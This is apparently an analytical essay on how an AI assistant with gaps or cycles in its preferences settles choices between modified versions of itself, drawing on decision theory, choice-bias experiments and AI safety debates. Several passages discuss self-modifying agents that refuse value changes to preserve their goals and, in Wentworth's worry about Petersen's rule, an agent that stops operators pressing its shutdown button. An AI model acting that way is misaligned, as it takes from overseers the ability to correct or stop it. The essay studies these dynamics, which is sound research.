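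But the assistant's endorsement of the coin would have applied equally to C. It explains why the assistant accepts the result without referring to anything about B. Kay illustrates this with a bizarre policy of treating liking vanilla as a reason against having it. If someone could stick to this policy, it would end their indecision just as well as the usual one. So the usefulness of having some policy can't explain the connection between a choice and what the agent likes.

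Kay thinks that when an agent can't reach a belief about what it ought to do, rationality permits it to take an option simply because it favours that option. This gives the agent's attitudes a direct role, and it seems right for someone who likes vanilla, dislikes chocolate, and thinks neither is objectively better. But it doesn't help when there is a true gap in the assistant's preferences, because if the assistant favoured B even slightly in this way, its preferences would have settled the choice.

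If the agent endorsed the procedure beforehand, the procedure is therefore its own, and it has good reason to accept the result. But that endorsement doesn't make the choice of B over C the agent's judgement.

### Committing to the result

Chang thinks an agent can do more than accept the result. Some of our reasons, which Chang calls given reasons, come from facts outside us. When these favour neither option, and the options are comparable but not equally good, the agent can create a further reason by committing to a feature of one of them. Someone undecided about having a child might commit to forming a bond with a child, and would then have most reason to become a parent. Similarly, the assistant might commit to candour and so have a reason to adopt B.

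The standard objection is that this would let agents create any reasons they liked. A gangster could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy in the knees just by choosing to. Chang replies that given reasons take priority and commitment can settle only what they leave open. The assistant could not justify adopting D by committing to it, because its given reasons already rule D out.

A person can choose an option without committing to it. Many people take the path of least resistance without putting themselves behind it, which Chang calls drifting and still considers rational. Chang writes that law schools are "populated with drifters." A person can also plump for an option, which means picking it arbitrarily. If the assistant took B because it came first, it would be drifting or plumping, and it would have to do something further to make B its own.

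Michael Bratman, a philosopher of intention and planning, gives policies a similar role. Sartre described a young man torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. On Bratman's approach, if the young man's values leave both options open, he can still settle on a policy of giving his mother's needs special weight when he deliberates. Such policies represent the agent's own standpoint because they help tie the agent's plans and actions together over time. The assistant might likewise adopt a policy of giving candour more weight, and plan around it from then on.

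Chang objects that someone may just happen to operate under a policy, perhaps because of brainwashing, and asks why that policy should then define who they are. This is a natural worry about a language model, whose policies come from training it had no say in.

Both accounts must also explain the commitment itself. If the assistant had no more reason to commit to candour than to caution, a sampled token may have caused it to commit to candour. Running the model again might produce an equally firm commitment to caution. Chang would probably say that asking for a further reason misses the point, because commitments create reasons rather than follow from them. That answer has some appeal when applied to people, who feel that committing is something they do, but it is harder to accept for a system in which we could find the random draw and change it.

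I think this objection shows that commitment can't explain why the assistant first took B rather than C. It doesn't show that B can never become the assistant's own. Someone can end up in a city by accident, come to love it, and stay for that reason.

It can be difficult to tell whether this has happened. Once B is running, it judges by B's values, so it will probably approve of B, just as the reluctant father approved of fatherhood. C would probably have approved of C. It would be more informative if B kept to its ranking when candour was costly, and after learning that list order had put B in charge. Chang points out that people can have commitments they deny, like the self-described bachelor who would give his life for his partner of several decades. A language model can easily do the reverse and announce a commitment that has no effect on what it does. (How an arbitrary pick could gain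 a lasting hold on behaviour is a separate, causal question.)

### Merely picking

The last position accepts the argument and holds that the assistant's verdict on B and C consisted only in picking B. This fits Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's distinction between picking and choosing, and it needn't be a criticism of the assistant. Stone holds that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances.

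This argument may seem to prove too much, because the assistant's present values also depend on accidents, such as a training seed and the wording of its first prompt. If B isn't the assistant's own because an accident installed it, why is A?

But the argument is about what explains a verdict, and it doesn't require the values behind it to have been acquired for good reasons. A woman who is Catholic because of where she was born can still give up meat on Fridays for Catholic reasons. Similarly, if B gives a user unwelcome advice because it values candour, that decision is B's own, however B came to be running.

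Chang complains that this position leaves agents with nothing to contribute when their reasons don't settle a choice. It does make hard choices look less like self-creation than many people would like, but it seems to me the most accurate of the four positions in describing the moment when the assistant answered "B".

### Five cases

Suppose again that the assistant prefers both B and C to A and has a gap between them. Here are five ways it could end up with B:

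- **Coin.** It decides to toss a fair coin, and the coin favours B.
- **Sampled token.** It tries to answer the question, its scores for B and C are almost equal, and the random draw produces "B".
- **Radiation.** A particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the scores, which lifts B above C.
- **Habit.** Training has left it with a tendency to take the first option, and B happens to come first.
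- **Arranged order.** It has the same habit, and an operator who wants B and knows about the habit puts B first.

The table shows whether each position would count taking B rather than C as the assistant's own verdict.

| Case | The agent is the mechanism | Prior endorsement suffices | Later commitment suffices | It merely picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Yes | Yes | Only if it goes on to commit to B | No, though tossing the coin was its own choice |
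| Sampled token | Yes | Only if it had accepted sampling as a way to settle such cases | Only if it goes on to commit to B | No |
| Radiation | Yes on the simple view; no if faults don't count | No | Only if it goes on to commit to B | No, and it hardly even picked |
| Habit | Yes | Only if it had adopted the habit as a rule | Only if it goes on to commit to B | No |
| Arranged order | Yes | Only if it had accepted that others might set the order to suit themselves | Only if it commits to B knowing about the arrangement | No; the operator chose B |

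The coin and the sampled token may be equally random, but the assistant adopted only the coin as a method. The developers included the randomness from sampling and tried to keep out the randomness from radiation. That difference matters a great deal to someone repairing the system, but it gives the assistant no more reason to favour B in the sampling case than in the radiation case.

Later commitment treats the first four cases alike because it depends on what happens afterwards. This is plausible for the coin but strange for the radiation, because a hardware fault would become a considered position once B had settled in. But people sometimes build their lives around the results of accidents, and we don't usually tell them that those lives aren't their own.

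The assistant's internal processing is exactly the same whether B comes first by chance or because the operator arranged the list, so a theory based only on that processing has to treat the two cases alike. But nobody's preference explains why B won in the first case. In the second, the operator's preference explains it, so the operator chose B over C, and reporting the result as the assistant's decision would be seriously misleading.

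### What depends on the answer

An agent can be responsible for choosing one option over another even if its preferences don't explain the choice. A thief who tosses a coin to decide which of two shops to rob is fully responsible for robbing that shop. If the assistant should have seen that both B and C would mislead users, the fact that list order settled which one it installed is no excuse. This assumes that an AI system can be responsible for anything. If it can't, the same reasoning applies to the people who let it decide. In the arranged case, the operator is responsible for the choice of B rather than C, even though the assistant gave the answer.

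Whether the assistant has consented to a modification depends on what question it was answering. If the operator only needs to know whether the assistant objects to B, the answer "B" is fairly good evidence that it doesn't, at least if the assistant readily rejects versions it dislikes. That could be enough consent for installing either version. It isn't enough to claim that the assistant asked for B in particular, and an operator who arranged the list to get that answer should not rely on it. A fair coin flip is a better basis for consent, since the assistant agreed to accept whichever version came up.

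B's approval after the change can't replace A's consent before it. Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman, which Chang discusses, shows how the two can conflict. As a young socialist, the nobleman arranges to give his future wealth to the peasants. He expects to become conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to do so, whatever he says later. Parfit seems to treat the young man as the real self. Chang doubts that the earlier self is the real one in general, because someone who has a child needn't have been more truly themselves beforehand. If A and B disagree about whether the change should have happened, neither automatically speaks for the assistant.

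The answer matters most to someone trying to learn the assistant's values. In all five cases, the result is compatible with the assistant having no preference between B and C. If the assistant was working properly, an observer can infer that it found B acceptable and didn't prefer C by much. They can't infer that it ranks candour above caution, even if it tossed the coin willingly, gave valid consent, and takes full responsibility for the result. Someone who records the decision as "the assistant chose B" and trains its successor on that record could teach the successor a preference the assistant never had.

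## How an arbitrary pick becomes a lasting preference

If the assistant adopts version B rather than C only because the prompt listed B first, it might switch when a later prompt lists C first. The pick lasts only if it makes the assistant more likely to choose B again. That can happen because version B judges later changes by its own values, because the assistant follows a plan it has already begun, or because it treats its past picks as evidence of what it values.

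### When the new version judges the next change

While the assistant is running A, it has a preferential gap between B and C. That gap may disappear once it is running B or C, because B might well object to letting caution override candour, and C might object to giving caution no special weight. If each version judges proposed changes by its present values, neither will agree to become the other. A single sampled token can then have a permanent effect, even though A would have accepted either version.

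An arbitrary pick becomes a lasting preference only if it changes the values the AI uses to judge later changes. If B and C differed only in how they laid out tables, B would have no more reason than A to refuse C, and the next pick could be C.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a forum post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, Thornley explains why gaps are easier to lose than preferences. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to protect that preference, because without it the agent might later take y. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to protect the gap, because if it came to prefer x, it would take x, which it already found acceptable. So a self-modifying agent may let preferences replace its gaps and then protect those preferences.

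Thornley considers this a serious limitation of his proposal, which relies on gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down. He mentions a possible solution from Timothy L. Williamson, who argues that closing a gap often leads the agent to make other choices that look bad from its current perspective. A short version of this argument did not convince Thornley.

### Settling the matter once, by lot

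In the post, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to close them, and that it may do so with a random draw. Their example is two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. The assistant is in the same position if either of two considerations can rule out a change. Suppose that, from best to worst, it ranks the versions B+, B, C for candour and C, B+, B for caution. B+, which is B with its spelling corrected, ranks above B in both cases. But C is last for candour and first for caution, so the assistant has a gap between C and each of the other two.

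Suppose also that half of the assistant's runs start with B and half with C. In each run, the operator offers first to replace B with C, and then to replace C with B+. The vetoes block both swaps, so the assistant ends up with B in half of its runs and C in the other half.

The AI now adopts a compromise between candour and caution. It drops candour's veto on the swap from B to C, and a coin toss determines whether it also drops caution's veto on the swap from C to B+. Before the toss, the chance of ending up with C is still one half. The other half is now a chance of B+ instead of B, and B+ is better in terms of both candour and caution.

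Wentworth and Lorell have the agent draw its random numbers as soon as it makes the deal. If the draw is a coin toss and it lands heads, the agent prefers B+ to C from then on. The deal thus turns the result of a one-time tie-breaker into a lasting preference.

Thornley objects that the deal is only worth making because the assistant considers each swap in isolation. An assistant that looked ahead would see that two swaps lead from B to B+, and could make both without adopting any new preference. Wentworth replies that a realistic agent doesn't know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain later offer as a lottery and compare lotteries.

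Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their agents to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they make the deal. They point out that this could still describe a system whose preferences a designer or a training process optimises in advance. The argument seems strongest for such systems, since training can take many sequences of offers into account even if the resulting model cannot. It is much weaker for an assistant that can plan.

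### Following a plan already begun

An agent that looks ahead needs a way to choose among plans that its preferences don't rank. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent starts with the plans that are acceptable to it now, drops any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point, and can pick any that remain.

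In the earlier pair of trades, from A to B and then from B to A−, the assistant can plan to keep A, to move to B and stay there, or to move to B and then to A−. The last plan is worse than keeping A, so the rule excludes it. If the assistant plans to move to B and stay there, it will later turn down A−, although it has no preference between B and A−. The past plan serves only as a tie-breaker, as Thornley says of agents that stick to a plan in this way.

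Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never takes a course that foreseeably leaves it worse off than another it could have taken, even under uncertainty. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari to argue similarly that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a sequence of choices.

The exchange under Petersen's post is about whether such an agent keeps the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth argues that the rule just moves the loss of those gaps to the beginning, when the agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans. From then on, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He worries that an agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might then stop its operators from pressing it, and that the possibility of it having picked a different plan would be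 little reassurance.

Petersen replies that the agent's later behaviour does not show that the other plans were impermissible. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but it still picked its direction arbitrarily. Similarly, an agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ if it saw the same menu again, which it would not do if it strictly preferred B. He adds that his rule was never meant to ensure safe shutdown by itself, and that Thornley's proposal has further requirements for that.

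Wentworth and Petersen can both be right, because Wentworth is asking what the agent will do and Petersen is asking what its preferences allow. While the agent's plan is running, Wentworth's question is more useful for judging whether a pick will last. The mule that sets off for the hay, for example, will reach it. If the plan covers every situation the agent expects to meet, the agent may never pick again.

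But the rule holds the agent to its plan less tightly than Wentworth's description suggests. Having moved to B, the assistant must refuse A−, but it may still go back to A if someone offers it. Thornley gives the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades back, and then declines to trade A for B+. (Another commenter points out that an agent that simply liked A best could do the same by a roundabout route, so a single run like this doesn't prove that a gap survived.)

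Options the agent didn't foresee can constrain it further. If the assistant moved to B believing it would face no more choices, and was then unexpectedly offered A−, it would refuse under an extended version of Petersen's rule, because it knows it could have kept A. Petersen proves that these constraints have a limit. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, the choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

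For example, if all candour-first versions form one class and all caution-first versions form another, the rule may settle which version is best within each class, but it never forces a choice between the two winners. This leaves the assistant's most important gap open. The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare x with y and y with z, it can also compare x with z. That is a strong assumption for versions that mix candour and caution in different proportions.

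Following a plan can also create real reasons to continue. Suppose the hay and the water are each five metres from the mule, in directions at right angles to each other. After walking four metres towards the hay, the mule is one metre from it and about 6.4 metres from the water. If it was indifferent at the start, it now prefers the hay because the walk is shorter. If it had a preferential gap, a few metres might make no difference, and then only the plan keeps it on course. Similarly, if an assistant has spent a week testing B and would have to start again with C, the work already done easily settles a tie but may not settle a wide gap.

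### Does it matter which tie-breaker the agent adopts?

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Max H argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences, even infinitely many, is very close to one with complete preferences. It lacks only a fairly simple function to break ties between things it is "already very close to indifferent about." On this view, adding any such function makes the agent an ordinary utility maximiser, and the choice of function is unlikely to make an important difference to its behaviour.

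Not every tie-breaking function turns an agent into a utility maximiser. "Take whichever version comes first in the prompt" breaks ties, but it doesn't give an assistant a utility function over versions, because the result changes with the order. A function that handles each pair separately can even create a cycle. Suppose the assistant already prefers B+ to B but has no preference between C and either of them. If the function picks B over C and C over B+, the assistant then prefers B to C, C to B+, and B+ to B. To produce a utility maximiser, the function must supply one consistent ranking that preserves the assistant's existing preferences.

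Thornley's example of a person choosing a career can test the rest of the claim. Each career has a score for love and a score for money, but the person has no exact exchange rate between the two. The weight on love could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remainder on money. The person prefers one career to another only if it does at least as well at both ends of the range and better at one of them. Fixing the weight at a single number gives a consistent tie-breaking function.

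The last row of the table adds a second accounting job, slightly more enjoyable and slightly worse paid than the first.

| Career | Love | Money | Total if love's weight is 0.4 | Total if love's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Second accounting job | 0.1 | 9.9 | 5.98 | 4.02 |

The person has a gap between the two accounting jobs, because each job's total is higher at one end of the range. Whichever job the tie-breaker picks, its total is at most 0.02 below the other's under either weighting, and the two working lives would be almost the same. Max H's claim is right about cases like this.

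The gap between accountant and musician is a hundred times as large. One weight makes the person an accountant and the other makes them a musician, and each result is 2 points worse according to the weight that wasn't picked. The person also isn't close to indifferent, since the accountant's money score would have to rise from 10 to more than 15 before they preferred accountancy at both ends of the range. The tie-breaking function may be simple to write, as Max H says, but it can have large effects.

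The choice of function can matter even if the agent only compares near-equals. Suppose an accountant receives 100 offers in a row, each giving up 0.1 of money for 0.1 of love. If love's weight is fixed at 0.6, every offer is a slight improvement, and the person accepts them all and ends up a musician. If the weight is fixed at 0.4, every offer is a slight loss, so the person declines them all and remains an accountant. An assistant that modifies itself in small steps could likewise change a great deal in the direction set by its tie-breaker, without ever choosing between very different versions of itself.

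One commenter also objects that an agent following Thornley's rule adds a new preference every time it has to choose without one, so it ends up with complete preferences anyway. Thornley accepts that something like this happens, but says the agent would first have to face a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen. Max H also allows that an agent could avoid completion if its creators didn't give it a tie-breaking function and it was stable enough never to acquire one.

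### Resolving a cycle without picking a winner

An agent with circular preferences could make them consistent without favouring any of the options. *One path to coherence*, a forum post, proposes making the preferences conditional on context. The assistant that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would stop ranking versions and instead value answering "A" when asked about A and B, "B" when asked about B and C, and "C" when asked about C and A. These three preferences are about what it does in different situations, so they don't conflict, and a utility function can represent them.

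In the post, the idea comes from models trained purely to predict text. An ideal predictor can continue a story about someone who gains money as easily as one about someone who loses it. It has no preference between those states of the world, but it consistently favours outputs that fit the input. Conditional preferences are the simplest way for such a system to become consistent, because ranking states of the world would conflict with the many conditional preferences it already has. According to the post, the opposite is probably true of people, since most of their preferences concern the world and a single cycle of preferences is hard to separate from the rest.

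A tie-breaking function and the one-step repairs that reverse one preference in the cycle both change the agent's future behaviour, while conditioning on context preserves its present behaviour exactly. The assistant keeps the same pattern of answers and never settles on B, so no arbitrary pick becomes a lasting preference for B.

If someone offers the assistant the money pump's trades, it will keep giving up checking time on every round, even though its preferences are now perfectly consistent. The post accepts this and adds that, in competition, agents that become consistent in ways that save resources will tend to survive better or control more of the environment. So a cycle preserved this way is most likely to last where there is no selection against wasting resources.

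The method also doesn't filter out arbitrary patterns. If the context includes the order of the options, "take B when the prompt lists B first" can become one of the assistant's preferences. An implementation detail would then be part of what the assistant values, just because the assistant was preserving its behaviour.

### Treating past picks as evidence

People often learn what they like partly from what they choose. This is sensible if they usually choose things because they like them, but misleading when a tie-breaker determined the choice.

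In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item tends to go up and the rejected one down. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone rates two holidays at 5 but really likes one slightly more. They will probably choose that one, and a second rating, with fresh random error, will on average be closer to the truth. The ratings move apart because the choice revealed a difference that the first rating had missed.

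Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, got around this problem by making the choice blind. They told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would appear too briefly to read consciously, and asked them to choose one. No names actually appeared, so the choice could not reveal any existing preference. Participants then learned which destination they had supposedly chosen, and rated it more highly than before. When a computer chose for them, their ratings did not shift in this way.

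Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) found a similar effect of blind choices in young children and capuchin monkeys. A meta-analysis of ordinary choices by Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled 43 studies whose designs avoid Chen and Risen's problem, and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In another experiment by Sharot and colleagues (2012), also with ordinary choices, the change was still measurable two and a half to three years later. So the effect in people seems to be real but moderate, and it mostly concerns options that were already close, where a small shift is enough to settle a near-tie.

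The closest tests on language models concern facts rather than values. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models two latitudes for a city and asked which was right. They then asked for a final answer, either leaving the model's first answer visible or replacing it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

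These averages include trials in which the model received advice, supposedly from another model. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. When the answer was hidden, the model changed it more often the less confident it had been. It had no new information, so the changes came from random sampling and small differences in the prompt. In close cases, these transient tie-breakers could settle the choice again if the first answer was hidden, but showing the answer preserved the first result. Seeing the answer also made the model overconfident by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden.

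In a test where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was shown, so it wasn't simply copying. A past answer, much like position bias, thus has most influence where the model has little else to go on. The first answer's influence also disappeared when the researchers attributed it to another model, much as people's ratings did not shift when a computer chose for them.

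A pick maintained this way may be easy to overturn. When the supposed adviser disagreed, the model abandoned its answer 39.2% of the time if the answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. It gave opposing advice at least twice the weight an ideal reasoner would have. An assistant that had stuck with B through a dozen reviews without objection might therefore drop it as soon as someone objected.

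GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck with visible answers more often than hidden ones, but all the models are now old. Latitudes also have a right answer, so a model might treat its past answer as evidence about the city rather than about itself. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes work by Zhuang and colleagues that comes closer to preference. They found that models misremember context in favour of options they have chosen, and distort their evaluations of neutral features. An assistant that did this would give better reasons for B each time it looked back, and a successor that read those reasons in a handover message could not easily tell that B was first picked because of list order.

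### The Pólya urn

A model called the Pólya urn shows how strongly this kind of feedback can reinforce an arbitrary pick. The urn starts with one ball marked B and one marked C. Each day, the assistant draws a ball at random, adopts that version for the day, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. The extra ball represents the evidence that the assistant takes from its own pick, or an extra example in its successor's training data.

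The first draw is equally likely to give B or C. If it gives B, the chance of B on the second draw is two thirds. The chance of drawing B, B, C is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and the chance of B, C, B is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, the chance of a sequence depends on how many Bs and Cs it contains, not on their order. Two Bs can occur in three draws in three ways, so the chance of exactly two is 3/12, or one quarter. The chances of none, one and three are also one quarter each.

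More generally, after n draws, every total for B from 0 to n has the same chance, 1/(n + 1). B's share of the draws eventually settles near a fixed value, but before the first draw, that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that eight of the first ten picks were B. The urn holds nine B balls and three C balls, so the next pick is B with probability 75%. The probability density of B's long-run share x is now proportional to x⁸(1 − x)². The chance that this share is above one half equals the chance of getting at most eight heads in eleven tosses of a fair coin:

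1 − (55 + 11 + 1)/2048 ≈ 0.97

So B keeps its majority with a probability of about 97%, although nothing about B ever favoured it.

| Picks so far | Chance that the next pick is B | Chance that B has the majority in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| B once | 67% | 75% |
| B three times out of three | 80% | 94% |
| B eight times out of ten | 75% | 97% |
| B five times out of ten | 50% | 50% |

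If the assistant learns nothing from its picks, each one is like a fair coin toss. Even after eight Bs in ten picks, A and B are equally likely to come next, and B's share drifts back towards one half. Lopsided records are also rarer, with eight or more of one kind in ten picks about 11% of the time, compared with 55% for the urn.

Early picks have far more influence than late ones. If the first pick is B, B's chance of a long-run majority rises from 50% to 75%. After 100 evenly divided picks, one more B raises the chance that the next pick is B only from 50% to 50.5%. Each pick also matters less if the urn starts with more balls. With 50 of each at the start, eight Bs in the first ten picks would give B only about a 72% chance of a long-run majority. So a few picks sway an assistant with a long, balanced record much less than they sway a new one.

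How strongly each pick counts matters even more. In the basic urn, C rarely disappears, and the assistant may go on taking it a quarter of the time. If the chance of each version is instead proportional to the square of its number of balls, eventually the same version is drawn every time. The effect was stronger still in Kumaran and colleagues' model, where a single pick was enough to stop it changing its answer when it could see that answer and received no advice. Across separate conversations with no shared memory, there may be no reinforcement at all. A real assistant could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on what its operator stores and whether anyone trains on it.

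An assistant that knew which of its picks were arbitrary could leave them out of the count. Once it has counted them, testing its preferences will not reveal the mistake. With nine balls for B and three for C, an operator who asks about the two in both orders will find B ahead by about 1.1 score units (the log-odds of 75%). That result is accurate, because the assistant now favours B. The operator would need a record of the original prompts to learn that list order produced the first few picks.

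## Whether the endpoint of consolidation can be predicted

Suppose a developer wants to predict which version the assistant will settle on. Tests have confirmed that its preferences among A, B and C are circular and that it dislikes D. The developer can confidently predict that it won't settle on D. Predicting which of the other three it will settle on would require facts unrelated to its preferences, such as which version next month's prompt will list first and which tokens the model will sample.

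Nobody could collect all those facts in advance, but a forecast that only rules out some versions, or gives the odds of each, can still be useful.

### The argument from small twists

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that self-modification makes an AI's eventual values much harder to predict. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that small twists in a young AI's thinking could let some odd preference win out over all the others.

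One argument starts from the fact that an AI can only judge its preferences by the preferences it already has. If two of them conflict, a slight difference in how the AI sees the conflict can determine which one survives, and the survivor then helps to judge the next conflict. For example, an AI with an urge to explore may replace that urge with explicit calculations of how useful each piece of information would be. But if it happens to be fond of the urge, it may keep it. Two AIs that start out equally curious can therefore end up with different values because only one of them is fond of its curiosity.

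They compare this with childhood. They know several people who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought they had on a particular day, at around age six. These people tend to doubt that the thought was inevitable. If something had prevented it that day, it might not have come on another day, or might not have had the same effect.

The comparison is weak evidence, because nobody can rerun a childhood without the thought, and people who would have turned out the same either way have no such story. With an AI, a developer can at least run several copies from the same starting point and see whether they end up with different values.

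Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that an AI whose preferences start out alien will very likely end up with alien ones. This is compatible with their claim that small twists decide the outcome, just as you can be almost sure that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which number will win. But the prediction requires that few of the endpoints the AI could reach would be good for people, and the argument from small twists doesn't establish that. In the assistant's case, for example, A, B and C might all be acceptable.

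### Several designs that would each keep themselves

One source of this uncertainty is what Yudkowsky calls a reflectively consistent degree of freedom. A self-modifying AI has one if it could have any of several properties and would normally choose only modifications that preserve whichever it has. The entry *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* in the online encyclopedia Arbital gives goals as the standard case. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it. For the same reason, an AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse to become one that wants something else.

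Greater intelligence does not remove this freedom. An AI that misunderstands general relativity, plays poker badly or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin will probably correct these faults as it improves, because they get in the way of almost any goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips has no similar reason to change that goal, because wanting paperclips doesn't hinder it in making them. Arbital suggests that the same is true of an agent's decision theory (the rule by which it chooses actions, given its beliefs and goals) and its prior (the beliefs it starts with before seeing any evidence). An agent with an unusual prior would, by default, want its copies to have that prior too.

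So a forecaster can't infer an AI's final values just from assuming it will become very intelligent and consistent. But an AI that already has one of these self-preserving designs is easy to forecast. If its only goal today is to make paperclips, that will probably still be its only goal in ten years. AIs that have not yet reached such a design are harder to forecast. While the assistant has a preferential gap between B and C, its next pick may be unpredictable. If it picks B, and B would refuse to become C, it is easy to forecast from then on.

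In the comments on the Arbital entry, one reader proposes building an AI that defers to people by adopting the decision theory or prior they would endorse after reflection, without protecting its interim ones. Someone objects in reply that the AI might learn a simple theory of human judgement that fits its training but fails in an unusual case. Even if the proposal worked, the forecaster would need to predict what people would endorse after reflection, and there may be no single answer to that either.

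### What people would want after reflection

On a popular view in ethics, people should value whatever they would value after ideal reflection, with full information and time to sort out their conflicts. But it is hard to say which process of reflection is ideal. Someone who reads two persuasive novels might end up with different values depending on which they read first. Letting people choose their own process may not help, because they can be torn about that too, and their choice might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. Nor is it enough that people approve of the process afterwards, since victims of successful brainwashing would also approve.

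In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model a community whose members each adjust their principles and judgements until the two fit together. Every member reaches a stable position, but it is surprisingly hard to get the community to converge on a small number of positions, even with many constraints on how the members deliberate. The agents are far simpler than people or AI systems, but the model shows that a process can reliably make each agent consistent without making different agents agree.

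Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to allow for this in a proposal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He used "spread" for cases where the result is unpredictable. For example, you might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one. The last case has spread, but the 30% is still a forecast and could be very accurate.

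He distinguished spread from "muddle", which is inconsistency. Someone who wants a banana only when they don't have one is muddled, even if their behaviour is completely predictable. The assistant's circular preferences are muddle, and the developer's uncertainty about where it will stop is spread.

Reflection can widen or narrow the range of possible endpoints. Uncertainty about what kind of person you want to become can affect a huge number of later decisions. But someone undecided between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. So even if the assistant is torn between B and C, further thought could reliably lead it to a version it hasn't considered yet.

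Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where spread was high, and to consult its programmers or shut down if humanity's wishes became too chaotic to extrapolate. He also thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. These rules make sense partly because the most reliable forecasts are often about what people would reject. For instance, a forecast that the assistant will avoid D doesn't depend on which of the other versions it ends up as.

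He left open whether different starting designs would lead to different stable endpoints or all to essentially the same one. If there were several good endpoints, he was content to reach any of them, even if a bird chirping outside the programmers' window had determined which. He and Soares are much less relaxed about such chance effects in their supplement. But the proposal starts from the wishes of all humanity, whereas the supplement is about AIs whose first preferences may be alien. How much the unpredictability matters depends on what the possible endpoints are like.

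### When a small difference matters

Small implementation details can decide the outcome, but a simple model shows why it doesn't follow that slightly different starting points always lead to endpoints that are far apart.

Suppose the assistant gives candour a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives caution the remaining 1 − w. At each review it strengthens whichever value it already favours by squaring the ratio of candour's weight to caution's. If w starts at 0.51, the ratio is about 1.04, and after seven reviews w is above 0.99. If w starts at 0.49, only 0.02 lower, it falls below 0.01 after the same seven reviews.

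But starting weights of 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to a weight near 1, although they are much further apart. A nudge of up to 0.01 can change the outcome only if w starts within 0.01 of one half. If w is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of that is only 2%.

Whether the endpoint can be predicted also depends on the rule for revising values. If each review instead moved w halfway towards 0.7, w would end near 0.7 wherever it started, and small changes along the way would have no lasting effect.

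Real values have many parts, which makes some dependence on detail more likely. Suppose the assistant has 100 independent weights, and each follows the squaring rule. The chance that at least one starts within 0.01 of its threshold is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. On average, though, only two of the hundred would be that close, and a small nudge would not change the endpoints of the other 98.

How much a difference in two weights matters overall depends on which values they apply to. If two assistants disagreed only about how long an apology should be, it would hardly matter, but a disagreement about whether people's consent counts for anything could matter enormously, especially if the assistants were powerful enough to pursue their values to extremes.

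Yudkowsky and Soares mostly say that small differences "can" lead to dramatic ones, and that seems right. Showing that small differences usually do so would require knowing how an AI revises its values, how often it is near a threshold, and how much the affected values matter.

### Odds from a stopping rule

The developer may be able to calculate the odds of each endpoint even when it can't predict which one the assistant will reach. Suppose the assistant starts with A and reviews its instructions once a week. At each review, it declares itself finished with probability q. Otherwise, it switches to the version it prefers to its current one. Its preferences are circular, so it goes from A to C, then to B, then back to A.

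It stops at A in the first review with probability q. To stop at C on the first lap, it must carry on once and then stop, which has probability (1 − q)q. For B, it must carry on twice, so the probability is (1 − q)²q. If it carries on three times, it is back at A and everything starts again. Adding up all the laps gives:

P(A) = q / (1 − (1 − q)³)

P(C) = (1 − q) × P(A)

P(B) = (1 − q)² × P(A)

| Chance of stopping at each review (q) | Ends with A | Ends with C | Ends with B | Average number of changes |
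|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 9 |

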